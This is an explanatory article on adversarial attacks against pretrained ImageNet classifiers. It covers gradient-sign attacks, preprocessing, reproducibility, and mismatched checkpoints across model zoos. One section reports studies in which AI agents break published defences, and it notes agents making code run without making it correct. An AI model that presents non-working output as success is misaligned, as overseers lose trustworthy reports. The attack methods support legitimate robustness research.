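# Pretrained image classifiers as targets in adversarial attack research: preprocessing, comparability and reproducibility

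## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and how an attack is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "washer" or "great white shark". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the network gets most of them right. In an adversarial attack, someone alters a picture slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, even though a person may see no difference.

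Much of the research on such attacks uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, but in attack papers the name nearly always means a smaller set created for a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe this set in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 categories and one correct label per photograph, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per category) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers who attack ImageNet classifiers usually work with the validation images. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images it labels correctly.

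A network's architecture specifies the operations it performs, and a checkpoint is a file of trained weights for that architecture. For ResNet-50, an architecture that recurs throughout the attack literature, PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page offers two checkpoints, each with 25,557,032 weights. One has a clean accuracy of 76.13% on ImageNet, and the other, trained with a newer recipe, has 80.858%. Public collections of checkpoints, with the code to load them, are called model zoos. PyTorch, a widely used software framework, has its own zoo, torchvision. Another is timm, which according to PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* page reached release 1.0.31 in November 2026 and covers architectures from the older VGG and Inception networks to recent vision transformers. A researcher can download a working classifier from either zoo with a line or two of code.

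### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. To the classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose that each lies between 0 and 1. An adversarial example for x is then an image x' that satisfies two conditions:

‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  f(x') ≠ y

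The difference δ = x' − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. The subscript p names the norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. The most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit picture. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to all of them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) orders the four usual norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) from those that produce sparse changes to those that produce dense ones.

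Budgets under different norms are not interchangeable. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) allows 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 5 under ℓ2. If every value in a 224 × 224 RGB image changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 12.2, more than twice the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 3.3/255.

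*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) replaces the condition f(x') ≠ y with f(x') ≠ f(x), which requires the predicted label to change, regardless of the correct label y. The two conditions are equivalent when the classifier labels the original image correctly. When it doesn't, the first condition already holds without any perturbation, which would be true of nearly 24% of ImageNet images for the older ResNet-50 checkpoint. Papers differ in how they handle those images when computing a success rate.

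Both conditions describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Many papers use "adversarial" more loosely than the definition, for every image an attack produces, including those the classifier still labels correctly.

Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. Cinà and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget attacks, which search for the worst error within a given ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. The natural result to report is a success rate at that ε for a fixed-budget attack and an average or median distance for a minimum-norm attack.

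### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how its output changes with each pixel. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint from a model zoo has this access to that model.

In a query attack, the attacker needs only to submit images to the target, read the output and improve the perturbation by trial and error. Some query attacks use the score that the target assigns to each label, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced an early decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack. It starts with a perturbation so large that the target already misclassifies the image, then shrinks the perturbation step by step while keeping the label wrong.

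In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and has no contact with the target until they try the result on it. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes on the same altered images. In the version that Li and colleagues test, the attacker knows what data the target learned from, but not its architecture, its weights or how it prepares images. Papers also commonly call the target the "victim" and the surrogate the "substitute".

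### The gradient-sign attacks

The simplest white-box attack takes a single step. It relies on the loss, J(x, y), a number that training pushes down and that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and changing the picture to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every value in the image, the direction and rate at which the loss would respond to a small change, and software computes all of it in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each entry and moved every value by the full budget:

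x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and explained why it works using a weighted sum. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product increases and the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 4,700 times m, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

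A real network is only roughly linear, and a gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. One long step can therefore miss. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method's inventors wanted speed and did not aim for the smallest perturbation that would work. The obvious repair is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, set out as the basic iterative method:

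x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 and set α to 1. They ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps at ε = 16. Later papers mostly call the method I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is similar but usually starts from a random point near x.

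A larger perturbation budget does little to strengthen the single-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack halved the accuracy of a pretrained Inception v3 network at the smallest budgets, then lowered it almost no further until ε passed 32. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) likewise gives an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet across budgets from 2 to 32.

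Iterating an attack can make it more or less effective, depending on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both the single-step and iterated attacks on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and the iterated attack on 99.6%. They then tested the same altered images on VGG-16, which had not been used to make them. The single-step images fooled it 54.6% of the time and the iterated ones 36.5%. The iterated attack was therefore much stronger in the white-box setting but clearly weaker in transfer to VGG-16, so a claim that one attack beats another means little unless it specifies the setting.

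### The network and its preprocessing

So far f has taken the image directly. But photographs vary in size and most classifiers take only a fixed size, so other code prepares the image first. This preprocessing covers everything between the image file and the network's input: decoding the file, rescaling, cropping and normalisation, which shifts and scales the numbers into the range used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues write t for the preprocessing and f for the network alone. The whole system, written f∘t, applies t first and then f, so its output for an image x is f(t(x)).

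torchvision's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that there is no standard preprocessing transform t, because t depends on how a model was trained and can differ even between two versions of its weights. In effect, t is part of the checkpoint. Using the wrong one can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs even without an attack.

The notation also shows whether the perturbation is added before or after preprocessing. An attacker who alters the picture before the system receives it has to fool f(t(x + δ)). The perturbation is then rescaled and cropped with the picture, and ε measures a change to the original picture. A researcher can instead prepare the image first and perturb the result, which, leaving normalisation aside, means fooling f(t(x) + δ). The perturbation then reaches the network intact, and ε measures a change to the small prepared image. *Sparse and Transferable Universal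 Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) explicitly describes the second approach, in which the image is resized and cropped, attacked, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and then normalised.

The second arrangement is convenient and is fine for studying the network by itself, but it assumes an attacker who can reach inside the system. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, researchers had tested decision-based attacks mainly on standalone networks (f without t).

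### One evaluation from start to finish

The transfer tests of Li and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the target, show the order of work.

1. Choose the checkpoints. A transfer attack needs at least two, a surrogate and a target. Li and colleagues took theirs from timm.
2. Choose the images. They drew 5,000 at random from the ImageNet validation images that all their target models label correctly, and undertook to publish the filenames.
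3. Preprocess the images for the model under attack. On the surrogate they recommend resizing to its default input size without cropping, because the attacker cannot know what the target's own preprocessing will do.
4. Run the attack. Each iterative method had 100 steps, of size 1/255 under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
5. Save the result, or don't. Common image formats such as PNG and JPEG store each value in 8 bits, so saving rounds the perturbation. Many researchers skip the file and pass the unrounded numbers straight on.
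6. Classify. Li and colleagues resized each adversarial image to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation (a rule for computing the new pixel values), kept the central 224 × 224 and gave that to ResNet-50. In several earlier transfer papers, they found, the authors had fed adversarial images to the target directly or had only resized them.
7. Count. They report the target's remaining accuracy on the adversarial images, where most papers report an attack success rate.

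Other teams made different choices at the same steps. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels, resized them to 224 × 224, and allowed ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. All three papers tested the iterated gradient-sign attack on ImageNet classifiers, but almost none of their figures can be compared across papers. Cinà and colleagues found the same problem when new attacks were compared with earlier ones, because the target models, measures of success, attack code and allowed computation differed.

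A reader can allow for such differences when the paper states them, but papers often don't. For example, "We attack a pretrained ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255" does not specify which of PyTorch's two checkpoints was used, how the images were selected, whether the perturbation was added before or after rescaling, or whether the result was saved to an image file and reloaded or kept in memory.

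## Why attack papers use released models without retraining them

A released model is a trained network whose weights anyone can download. Researchers who propose an attack usually use such a model unchanged as the target and, in a transfer attack, as the surrogate too. Li and colleagues write that most earlier transfer attacks used off-the-shelf surrogates, but no survey seems to have counted how many attack papers rely on released models. The closest count is in *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 query and transfer attacks. Its summary table lists 83 works under "pretrained surrogate" but has no matching entry for targets.

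### Cost and comparability

Training a network takes far more computation than attacking it. Training a ResNet-50 conventionally takes 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with a forward and a backward calculation for each image in each pass. That is about 115 million pairs of calculations. One step of a gradient attack needs one such pair per image, so Li and colleagues' main test, which runs 100 steps on each of 5,000 images, needs 500,000 pairs. By this estimate, training the network takes about 230 times as much computation as attacking it, and their benchmark covers 25 networks.

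Adversarial training takes even more computation. It teaches a network to resist attacks by attacking it throughout training and making it learn from the altered images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied it to 36 architectures, using a variant that saves computation by updating both the weights and the perturbation with each backward pass. For the ordinary versions of the same networks, they downloaded TensorFlow's weights.

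Researchers also reuse released models when training takes little computation, so the computation saved can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10, another common test set, has only 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, yet *BlackboxBench* (2023) supplies download links for the CIFAR-10 networks it attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) is a clearer case because its method requires training new surrogates. It still attacked networks that another team had released, and gave comparability with the state of the art as the reason.

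When two teams attack the same checkpoint, a difference between their results cannot come from the target, though it can still come from the images, the budget or the knowledge each attacker has. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more knowledge than the older attack it was compared with. In one case they gave the older attack a surrogate model too, and the claim that the new attack was better no longer held.

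### Trust in the target

A team that trains its own target also controls how easy the target is to fool. Even without meaning to cheat, it might stop training too early or choose poor settings. Readers would have trouble noticing, because clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested 68 undefended ImageNet targets and 17 with some built-in defence. Clean accuracy averaged 75.78% for the undefended networks and 71.66% for the defended ones, a small gap between groups with very different resistance to attack.

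If a checkpoint was public before the attack existed, its developers had no stake in the result, which removes the worry that they trained it to favour the attack. The attack's authors could still favour it by choosing which of the hundreds of public checkpoints to report. That choice is at least easier to check than choices made in training, because another team can run the same attack on the checkpoints the authors left out.

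### Realism

Attack papers often justify using released models with two claims together, that attackers can get the released weights and that companies deploy these models. The first is hard to dispute for ordinary photographs, because an attacker can download the same surrogate as a researcher. Suya and colleagues warn that other domains, especially security-critical ones, may not have a comparable supply of pretrained models.

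The claim about deployment is weaker. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies usually keep their parameters secret. Li and colleagues argue more modestly that an engineer might train and deploy any popular architecture, so an attacker wants perturbations that work on all of them. On this view, the released models are stand-ins for private ones.

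Released models' value as stand-ins for private systems depends heavily on the training data. In a typical ImageNet experiment, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same photographs and use the same 1,000 labels. A commercial service may have private training data and many more labels. Suya and colleagues note that Google's Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of possible labels. They think the most relevant practical case is an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, and they found almost no work on it. They also cite evidence that attack success can fall significantly when the surrogate's and target's training data don't overlap. A success rate measured between two released ImageNet models therefore probably overestimates success against a private system.

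*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) comes closer to practice, testing 180 combinations of surrogate configurations and attack algorithms in real computer vision settings. Its surrogates worked with ten ImageNet classes, and those that started from released weights pretrained on all of ImageNet were significantly more accurate than the others.

### What an attack result claims

The best argument for not retraining the target is that an attack result is the claim that a particular network f mislabels a particular altered image x', and anyone with the checkpoint can check it by running f on x'. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property in a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples. The language model must submit 1,000 perturbed images, and the score is the defended network's accuracy on them, regardless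 of how the images were made.

Retraining a target model produces a different network, so if an attack breaks a retrained copy of a defended network, the defence's inventors can reply that the copy was poor. They cannot make that objection if the attack breaks their own weights. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own benchmark. They may have simplified some defences or chosen worse settings than the inventors would have, so they do not treat a successful attack as conclusive against the defence at its best.

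The argument covers only claims about f. Most attack papers also claim that their method beats earlier methods, and some claim that one kind of network is easier to fool than another. These claims generalise beyond f, so it matters a great deal which networks are tested and how many.

### How the standard targets became standard

From about 2018, papers on transfer attacks repeatedly used the same small group of networks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used seven, all free to download from TensorFlow's model repository. Four had ordinary training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the 152-layer ResNet-v2. The other three, two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, had gone through ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the altered training images come from attacks on other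 networks.

The group was useful because it offered targets at two levels of difficulty, with plenty of room for the next paper to improve on both. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and tried them on all seven networks. The iterated gradient-sign attack, I-FGSM, fooled Inception-v3 itself on 99.9% of the images, the other three ordinary networks on 9–15%, and the adversarially trained ones on 1.5–3.3%. Their own attack randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation and carries momentum from one step to the next. It raised the rates to 48–64% on the other ordinary networks and 7–14% on the adversarially trained ones.

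Later papers followed the same choice. *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) picked four adversarially trained targets "following the common practice". *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reused the whole set-up of an earlier paper. Its 24 targets ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to vision transformers, and still included Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

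Li and colleagues broke with the old group more deliberately. They took ten models from timm: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M, ConvNeXt-B, four vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B) and MLP-Mixer-B, which has neither convolutions nor attention. They used each model as both surrogate and target. In 2026, Fenaux and colleagues used 181 models across ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The defended ones came from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of networks built to resist attack. The range of targets has widened considerably since 2018, but researchers still download nearly all of them.

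### Whether old targets still run

A checkpoint is useful only with code that can load it, and research code becomes harder to run as it ages. Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem while collecting defences for their benchmark. They started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. They used a simple text classifier to narrow these to just over 10,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, then a language model to narrow those to 1,652 possible defences. After dropping papers without a link to code, they sorted the rest by hand and chose 211 defence papers that differed from one another.

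Then they tried to run the code. Most of it did not work after a few hours of effort per defence, and they could reproduce 46 papers, or 22%. These correspond to 40 repositories and 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and outsiders have reimplemented others. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11, and missing instructions for installing the software or training a new model.

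The team cautioned that it was not calling the other 165 papers wrong. In many cases, it had failed to assemble a Python environment with the right software versions. The team also deliberately chose a diverse sample, so 22% is not an estimate for defence papers in general. Still, anyone who wanted to retrain these defences would have faced the same obstacles, while someone with the finished weights and code that loads them does not need training instructions.

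AI agents, language models that can run commands and react to the results, now do some of this work. In Carlini and colleagues' first tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. But those defences already ran, so the figures are little evidence of how well agents could repair the 165 that did not.

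CORE-Bench provides more direct evidence. An agent receives a paper's code, data and README, but no ready-made environment, and must get the code working and report a result. Princeton HAL now declares the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks and several others scored 97.4%. These tasks were easier than the problem Carlini and colleagues faced because someone had already verified the code for each one.

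Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomised study on 20 papers, but did not require that the code be known to work. People working alone took 2.11 times as long as people with an agent, and in 19 of 25 sessions the agent did everything after the initial set-up. The researchers measured time and recorded obstacles, but did not independently check whether the final numbers were right.

Other tests from 2026 give lower figures:

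- Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked agents to reproduce the central result of 100 recent machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. Claude, GPT and Gemini were too expensive to include, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do.
- Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, measured only whether an agent could build a working environment. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code managed 23.5 of 54 on average. A specialised agent using the same language models managed 43.5, at two to ten times the token consumption.
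- *ReproBridge* (2026) reports a mean success rate of 76.4% when agents started from the original code. It rose to 92.6% when they received a cleaned-up version with its environment, launch scripts and a guide.

Salunkhe and colleagues' comparison does not clearly show how much released weights help. The best overall agent's rate fell from 41% to 27% when weights were missing, which could be chance, and to 12% when code was missing, which could not. (The 15% rate belongs to a different agent.) Code seems to matter more than weights for getting any result at all, but weights matter for getting a result about the same network.

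An agent can also make code run without making it correct. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), a change during one experiment left a program that ran no computations and produced no output. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) observes that a correct set-up may not always exist. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they repaired a specific fault and 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. In attack research, breaking a rewritten defence may reveal a flaw in the rewrite rather than in the original. Many of the 165 failed defences could probably run today with an agent's help, but nobody seems to have published a retest.

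### Objections to released models

A checkpoint is the result of one training run. Training starts from random weights and shows the network its images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A different seed produces a different network, which may be easier or harder to fool. Using a larger test set doesn't show how much the attack's success rate would change with another seed. With 5,000 images and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, but this measures only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

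Testing a single released checkpoint is reasonable when the claim is about that checkpoint, because everyone who uses the released model uses it, so its particular weaknesses are worth knowing. To support a claim about an attack, researchers usually test many checkpoints, as Li and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues did. This makes the result less dependent on one unusual network, but it doesn't measure variation between seeds, because the networks also differ in architecture and training recipe.

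A more damaging objection is that researchers may tune their attacks, knowingly or not, to a few familiar networks. Li and colleagues warn that testing only on ResNet and Inception models would lead to different conclusions. They compared several attacks that train a second network to generate perturbations, including CDA and a variant of BIA, all with the same ResNet-152 surrogate. On three older targets, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, the BIA variant reduced average accuracy to 29.8% and CDA reduced it to 41.3%, so the BIA variant looks much stronger. Across all ten targets, average accuracy was 71.7% under the BIA variant and 70.0% under CDA, which puts CDA slightly ahead.

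Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks had computed perturbations only on undefended surrogate networks. Defended surrogates produced more effective attacks on defended targets on average, and leaving them out could understate the targets' loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Keeping some models out of the tuning helps with this problem. Retraining the same three networks would not, because the problem is the narrow choice of models. Li and colleagues tuned each attack's settings on 500 separate images with their ten models, then repeated the comparison on 15 models they had not used for tuning. Their conclusions mostly held, although a different combination of attack and surrogate performed best. Public model collections make this test easy enough that there is little excuse for omitting it.

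Finally, released models become outdated. Fooling Inception-v3 may be weak evidence that an attack works on the transformers people now use, and the old model files may depend on software that is hard to install. Benchmarks can add newer networks as model zoos release them. It still makes sense to keep one or two old targets for comparison with earlier results, provided that nobody averages them in as if they represented current practice.

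### When a new model is necessary

Researchers cannot answer some questions using only the models available for download, such as whether a training method makes networks easier to attack. Fenaux and colleagues and Awad and colleagues both asked how adversarial training affects surrogates. They agree that adversarially trained surrogates work better against adversarially trained targets, but they disagree about ordinary ImageNet targets. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points more, on average, than the best defended surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates did better, leaving ordinary targets with 26.58% accuracy, compared with 32.88% for ordinary surrogates.

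Several differences could explain this. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks with a budget of 4/255, while Awad and colleagues ran one with a budget of 16/255. The models also differed. Fenaux and colleagues used released defended models, which differ in much more than whether they had adversarial training. Awad and colleagues improved on this by using the same recipe for all their adversarially trained networks, but their ordinary networks came from a model zoo and were trained with whatever recipes its contributors had used. Part of the strong transfer between their adversarially trained networks may therefore come from the shared recipe. Separating the causes would require training an ordinary and an adversarial version of each network with otherwise identical recipes.

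ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but different training. When Li and colleagues used them as surrogates for SE, an attack designed for transformers, average target accuracy fell to 35.93% with ViT-B, 24.70% with BEiT-B and 18.61% with DeiT-B. If training alone can make that much difference, a difference in attack results between a released ResNet and a released transformer is weak evidence about convolutions and attention.

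Measuring variation between seeds also requires training new models, because model zoos rarely offer repeated runs of the same recipe. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) is an example of a controlled design. For each architecture, the researchers trained four networks on the same medical images, two starting from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They could then pair a surrogate and a target with the same or different types of initialization while keeping the data fixed. In other experiments, they trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of images, which avoids the unrealistic assumption that an attacker has the target's training data. Two released ImageNet models cannot avoid this assumption because they share training data.

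In some transfer attacks, the attacker leaves the target as released but trains the surrogate so that its perturbations transfer better. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. LGV continues training a released network at a high learning rate and collects a series of checkpoints. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attack pushes images away from the distribution of normal images. Li and colleagues compared all three with an untouched ResNet-50, first using plain I-FGSM and then a stronger attack that adds momentum and several random alterations of the image at each step. The table gives the average accuracy of nine other networks on the resulting images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

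| ResNet-50 surrogate | Plain I-FGSM | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |

With plain I-FGSM, every retrained surrogate beats the released checkpoint, and RFA and DRA beat it by about 40 points. With the stronger attack, RFA and DRA do worse than the checkpoint, and only LGV still beats it. Comparisons therefore still need the released checkpoint as a baseline, and they should include the strongest attack that can use it.

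Retraining also limits which models a study can include. Fenaux and colleagues began with 190 networks and dropped nine, some because their architectures are specialised for making predictions and do not support the further training that LGV requires, and the others because they ran out of memory. RFA, LGV and DRA also produce new surrogate weights, and unless a team publishes them, another team can repeat the method but not the same transfer test.

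## What a model's name leaves unspecified

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) lists the 16 networks in its experiments and their sources: six from torchvision, nine from timm, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another team's repository. This is more detail than "a pretrained ResNet-50" gives, but it doesn't identify which ordinary ResNet-50 was used, because torchvision already offered two checkpoints under that name. Anyone repeating the experiment has to find the checkpoint in the code or guess. How much a wrong guess would affect the results depends on how much networks with the same name can differ.

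### The same name in four model zoos

In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues compared networks that have the same name in different model zoos. They began with 11 popular zoos that accompany a machine learning framework and kept the four with the most image classifiers in common: torchvision, Keras Applications, TensorFlow Model Garden and the ONNX Model Zoo. They studied 36 architectures, each available in at least two of the four. They used the accuracies that the zoos reported instead of measuring them again, so a gap may come from how a zoo tested its network as well as how it trained it.

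Of the 35 architectures with reported clean accuracy, 12 differed between zoos by more than 0.96 percentage points, or 480 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The largest gap was 2.62 points. Keras's ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 78.31% for torchvision's ResNet-152 and 77.37% for torchvision's much shallower ResNet-101. Torchvision had the highest accuracy for 48% of its networks and the lowest for 41%, so readers can't correct for these differences by assuming that one zoo is better.

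Montes and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations in each network and inspected the code, and found larger differences. ONNX's "SqueezeNet 1.0" was actually SqueezeNet 1.1, a design that needs less computation, and torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many operations. A researcher who attacked ONNX's file would have unknowingly reported the wrong architecture.

The ResNet-v2 networks in TensorFlow Model Garden take images of 299 × 299 pixels, whereas the paper that introduced the architecture used 224 × 224. The larger size changes the attack problem as well as the running time. Each image has 268,203 values instead of 150,528, so an ℓ2 budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.5/255 instead of 3.3/255.

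Other networks differ from the papers that introduced them. Torchvision's AlexNet has 64 filters in its first layer, while the best-known AlexNet paper describes 96, and it omits that paper's normalisation layers. Torchvision cites a later paper by the same first author. Keras's ResNet-50 v2 shrinks the image at different points from the published design and adds pooling to some of its shortcuts, the connections that carry a block's input past the block. It needs 3.49 billion operations and is slightly more accurate than ONNX's version, which needs 4.12 billion.

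One of the reported discrepancies looks doubtful. Montes and colleagues write that torchvision's ResNet-101 has no convolutions on its shortcuts, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* adds one wherever a block changes the size of its output.

The team ran no attacks, so none of this measures attack success. But a white-box attack uses the gradient through every layer, so changing the layers changes what the attack computes. Comparing a new result on Keras's ResNet-50 v2 with an earlier one on ONNX's therefore means comparing attacks on two different networks.

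### Errors in converted weights

Researchers sometimes convert weights from one framework to another, for instance when their attack code needs PyTorch but the network was built in TensorFlow. The converter has to reproduce every operation in the new framework. In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues tested such conversions on four architectures and 5,500 ImageNet images. In the worst case, they converted a ResNet-101 from PyTorch to TFLite, a TensorFlow format for mobile devices, by way of ONNX and ordinary TensorFlow. The converted network labeled 37% of the images differently from the original.

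They suggest that frameworks implement the same operations differently and that the intermediate formats add small changes. Rounding alone is an unlikely explanation, however, because compiler settings that relax the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic changed no labels in the same study. A fault in one of the three conversion steps seems more likely, though the team did not trace it.

They also found a 57% disagreement for MobileNetV2, but this figure is harder to interpret. It compares a network converted from PyTorch with the TFLite network in TensorFlow's official repository, so it includes the ordinary disagreement between two sets of weights. The official TensorFlow and TFLite versions of DenseNet-121 mislabelled most images, so the team left them out.

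If a researcher attacked the converted ResNet-101, many images would count as successes without any perturbation. Comparing the model's labels for unmodified images before and after conversion would expose the problem. However, the two versions can agree on those images and still disagree on adversarial ones, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the point where the label changes, and a tiny numerical difference there can change it back.

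Version numbers can also be confusing. In the same study, Louloudakis and colleagues write that they used V1 of ResNet-101 from PyTorch because PyTorch did not provide V2. They meant the architecture, since ResNet v2 rearranges the operations inside each block. But the accuracy they report, 81.9%, matches torchvision's second set of weights for ResNet-101 (81.886%), not its first (77.374%). They apparently used version 1 of the architecture with version 2 of the weights.

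### torchvision's two sets of ResNet-50 weights

The name ResNet-50 can refer to the original architecture or to version 1.5, which torchvision uses. The two differ in where some blocks halve the width and height of their data by applying a filter at every second position (a stride of 2). The original architecture does this in the block's first convolution, which covers one position at a time. Version 1.5 does it in the second, which covers a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and PyTorch reports that this improves accuracy.

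Both of torchvision's ResNet-50 checkpoints use this design. Which one a program loads depends on how it asks:

| Request in the code | File | Clean accuracy | Image rescaled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pretrained=True` | resnet50-0676ba61.pth | 76.13% | 256 |
| `weights="IMAGENET1K_V1"` | resnet50-0676ba61.pth | 76.13% | 256 |
| `weights="IMAGENET1K_V2"` | resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth | 80.858% | 232 |
| `weights="DEFAULT"` | resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth | 80.858% | 232 |

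Calling `resnet50()` without specifying weights returns a network with random weights. The last column shows the size to which PyTorch's preprocessing resizes each photograph before cropping the central 224 × 224 pixels. This size is smaller for the V2 weights, so the crop includes slightly more of the photograph.

The two checkpoints were trained very differently. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) reports that V1 was trained for 90 passes over the images, with only simple cropping and flipping, and V2 for 600. V2's training also blended pairs of images and their labels, erased random patches, distorted colours and shapes, used label smoothing and averaged the weights over time. PyTorch added the changes one by one and attributes the largest gain, 1.8 points, to the longer training. It warns that this overstates the effect, because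 the new learning-rate settings and stronger image distortions were already in place. The old recipe would have gained much less from longer training alone.

Some of the improvement came from preprocessing. Rescaling images to 232 pixels instead of 256, with the weights fixed, raised accuracy by 0.224 percentage points, or 112 validation images. Researchers can therefore load the V2 weights, keep the old preprocessing code and test a slightly less accurate system than the one PyTorch describes. The program won't report an error, because a ResNet averages its final features over whatever grid of positions remains and so accepts images of almost any size.

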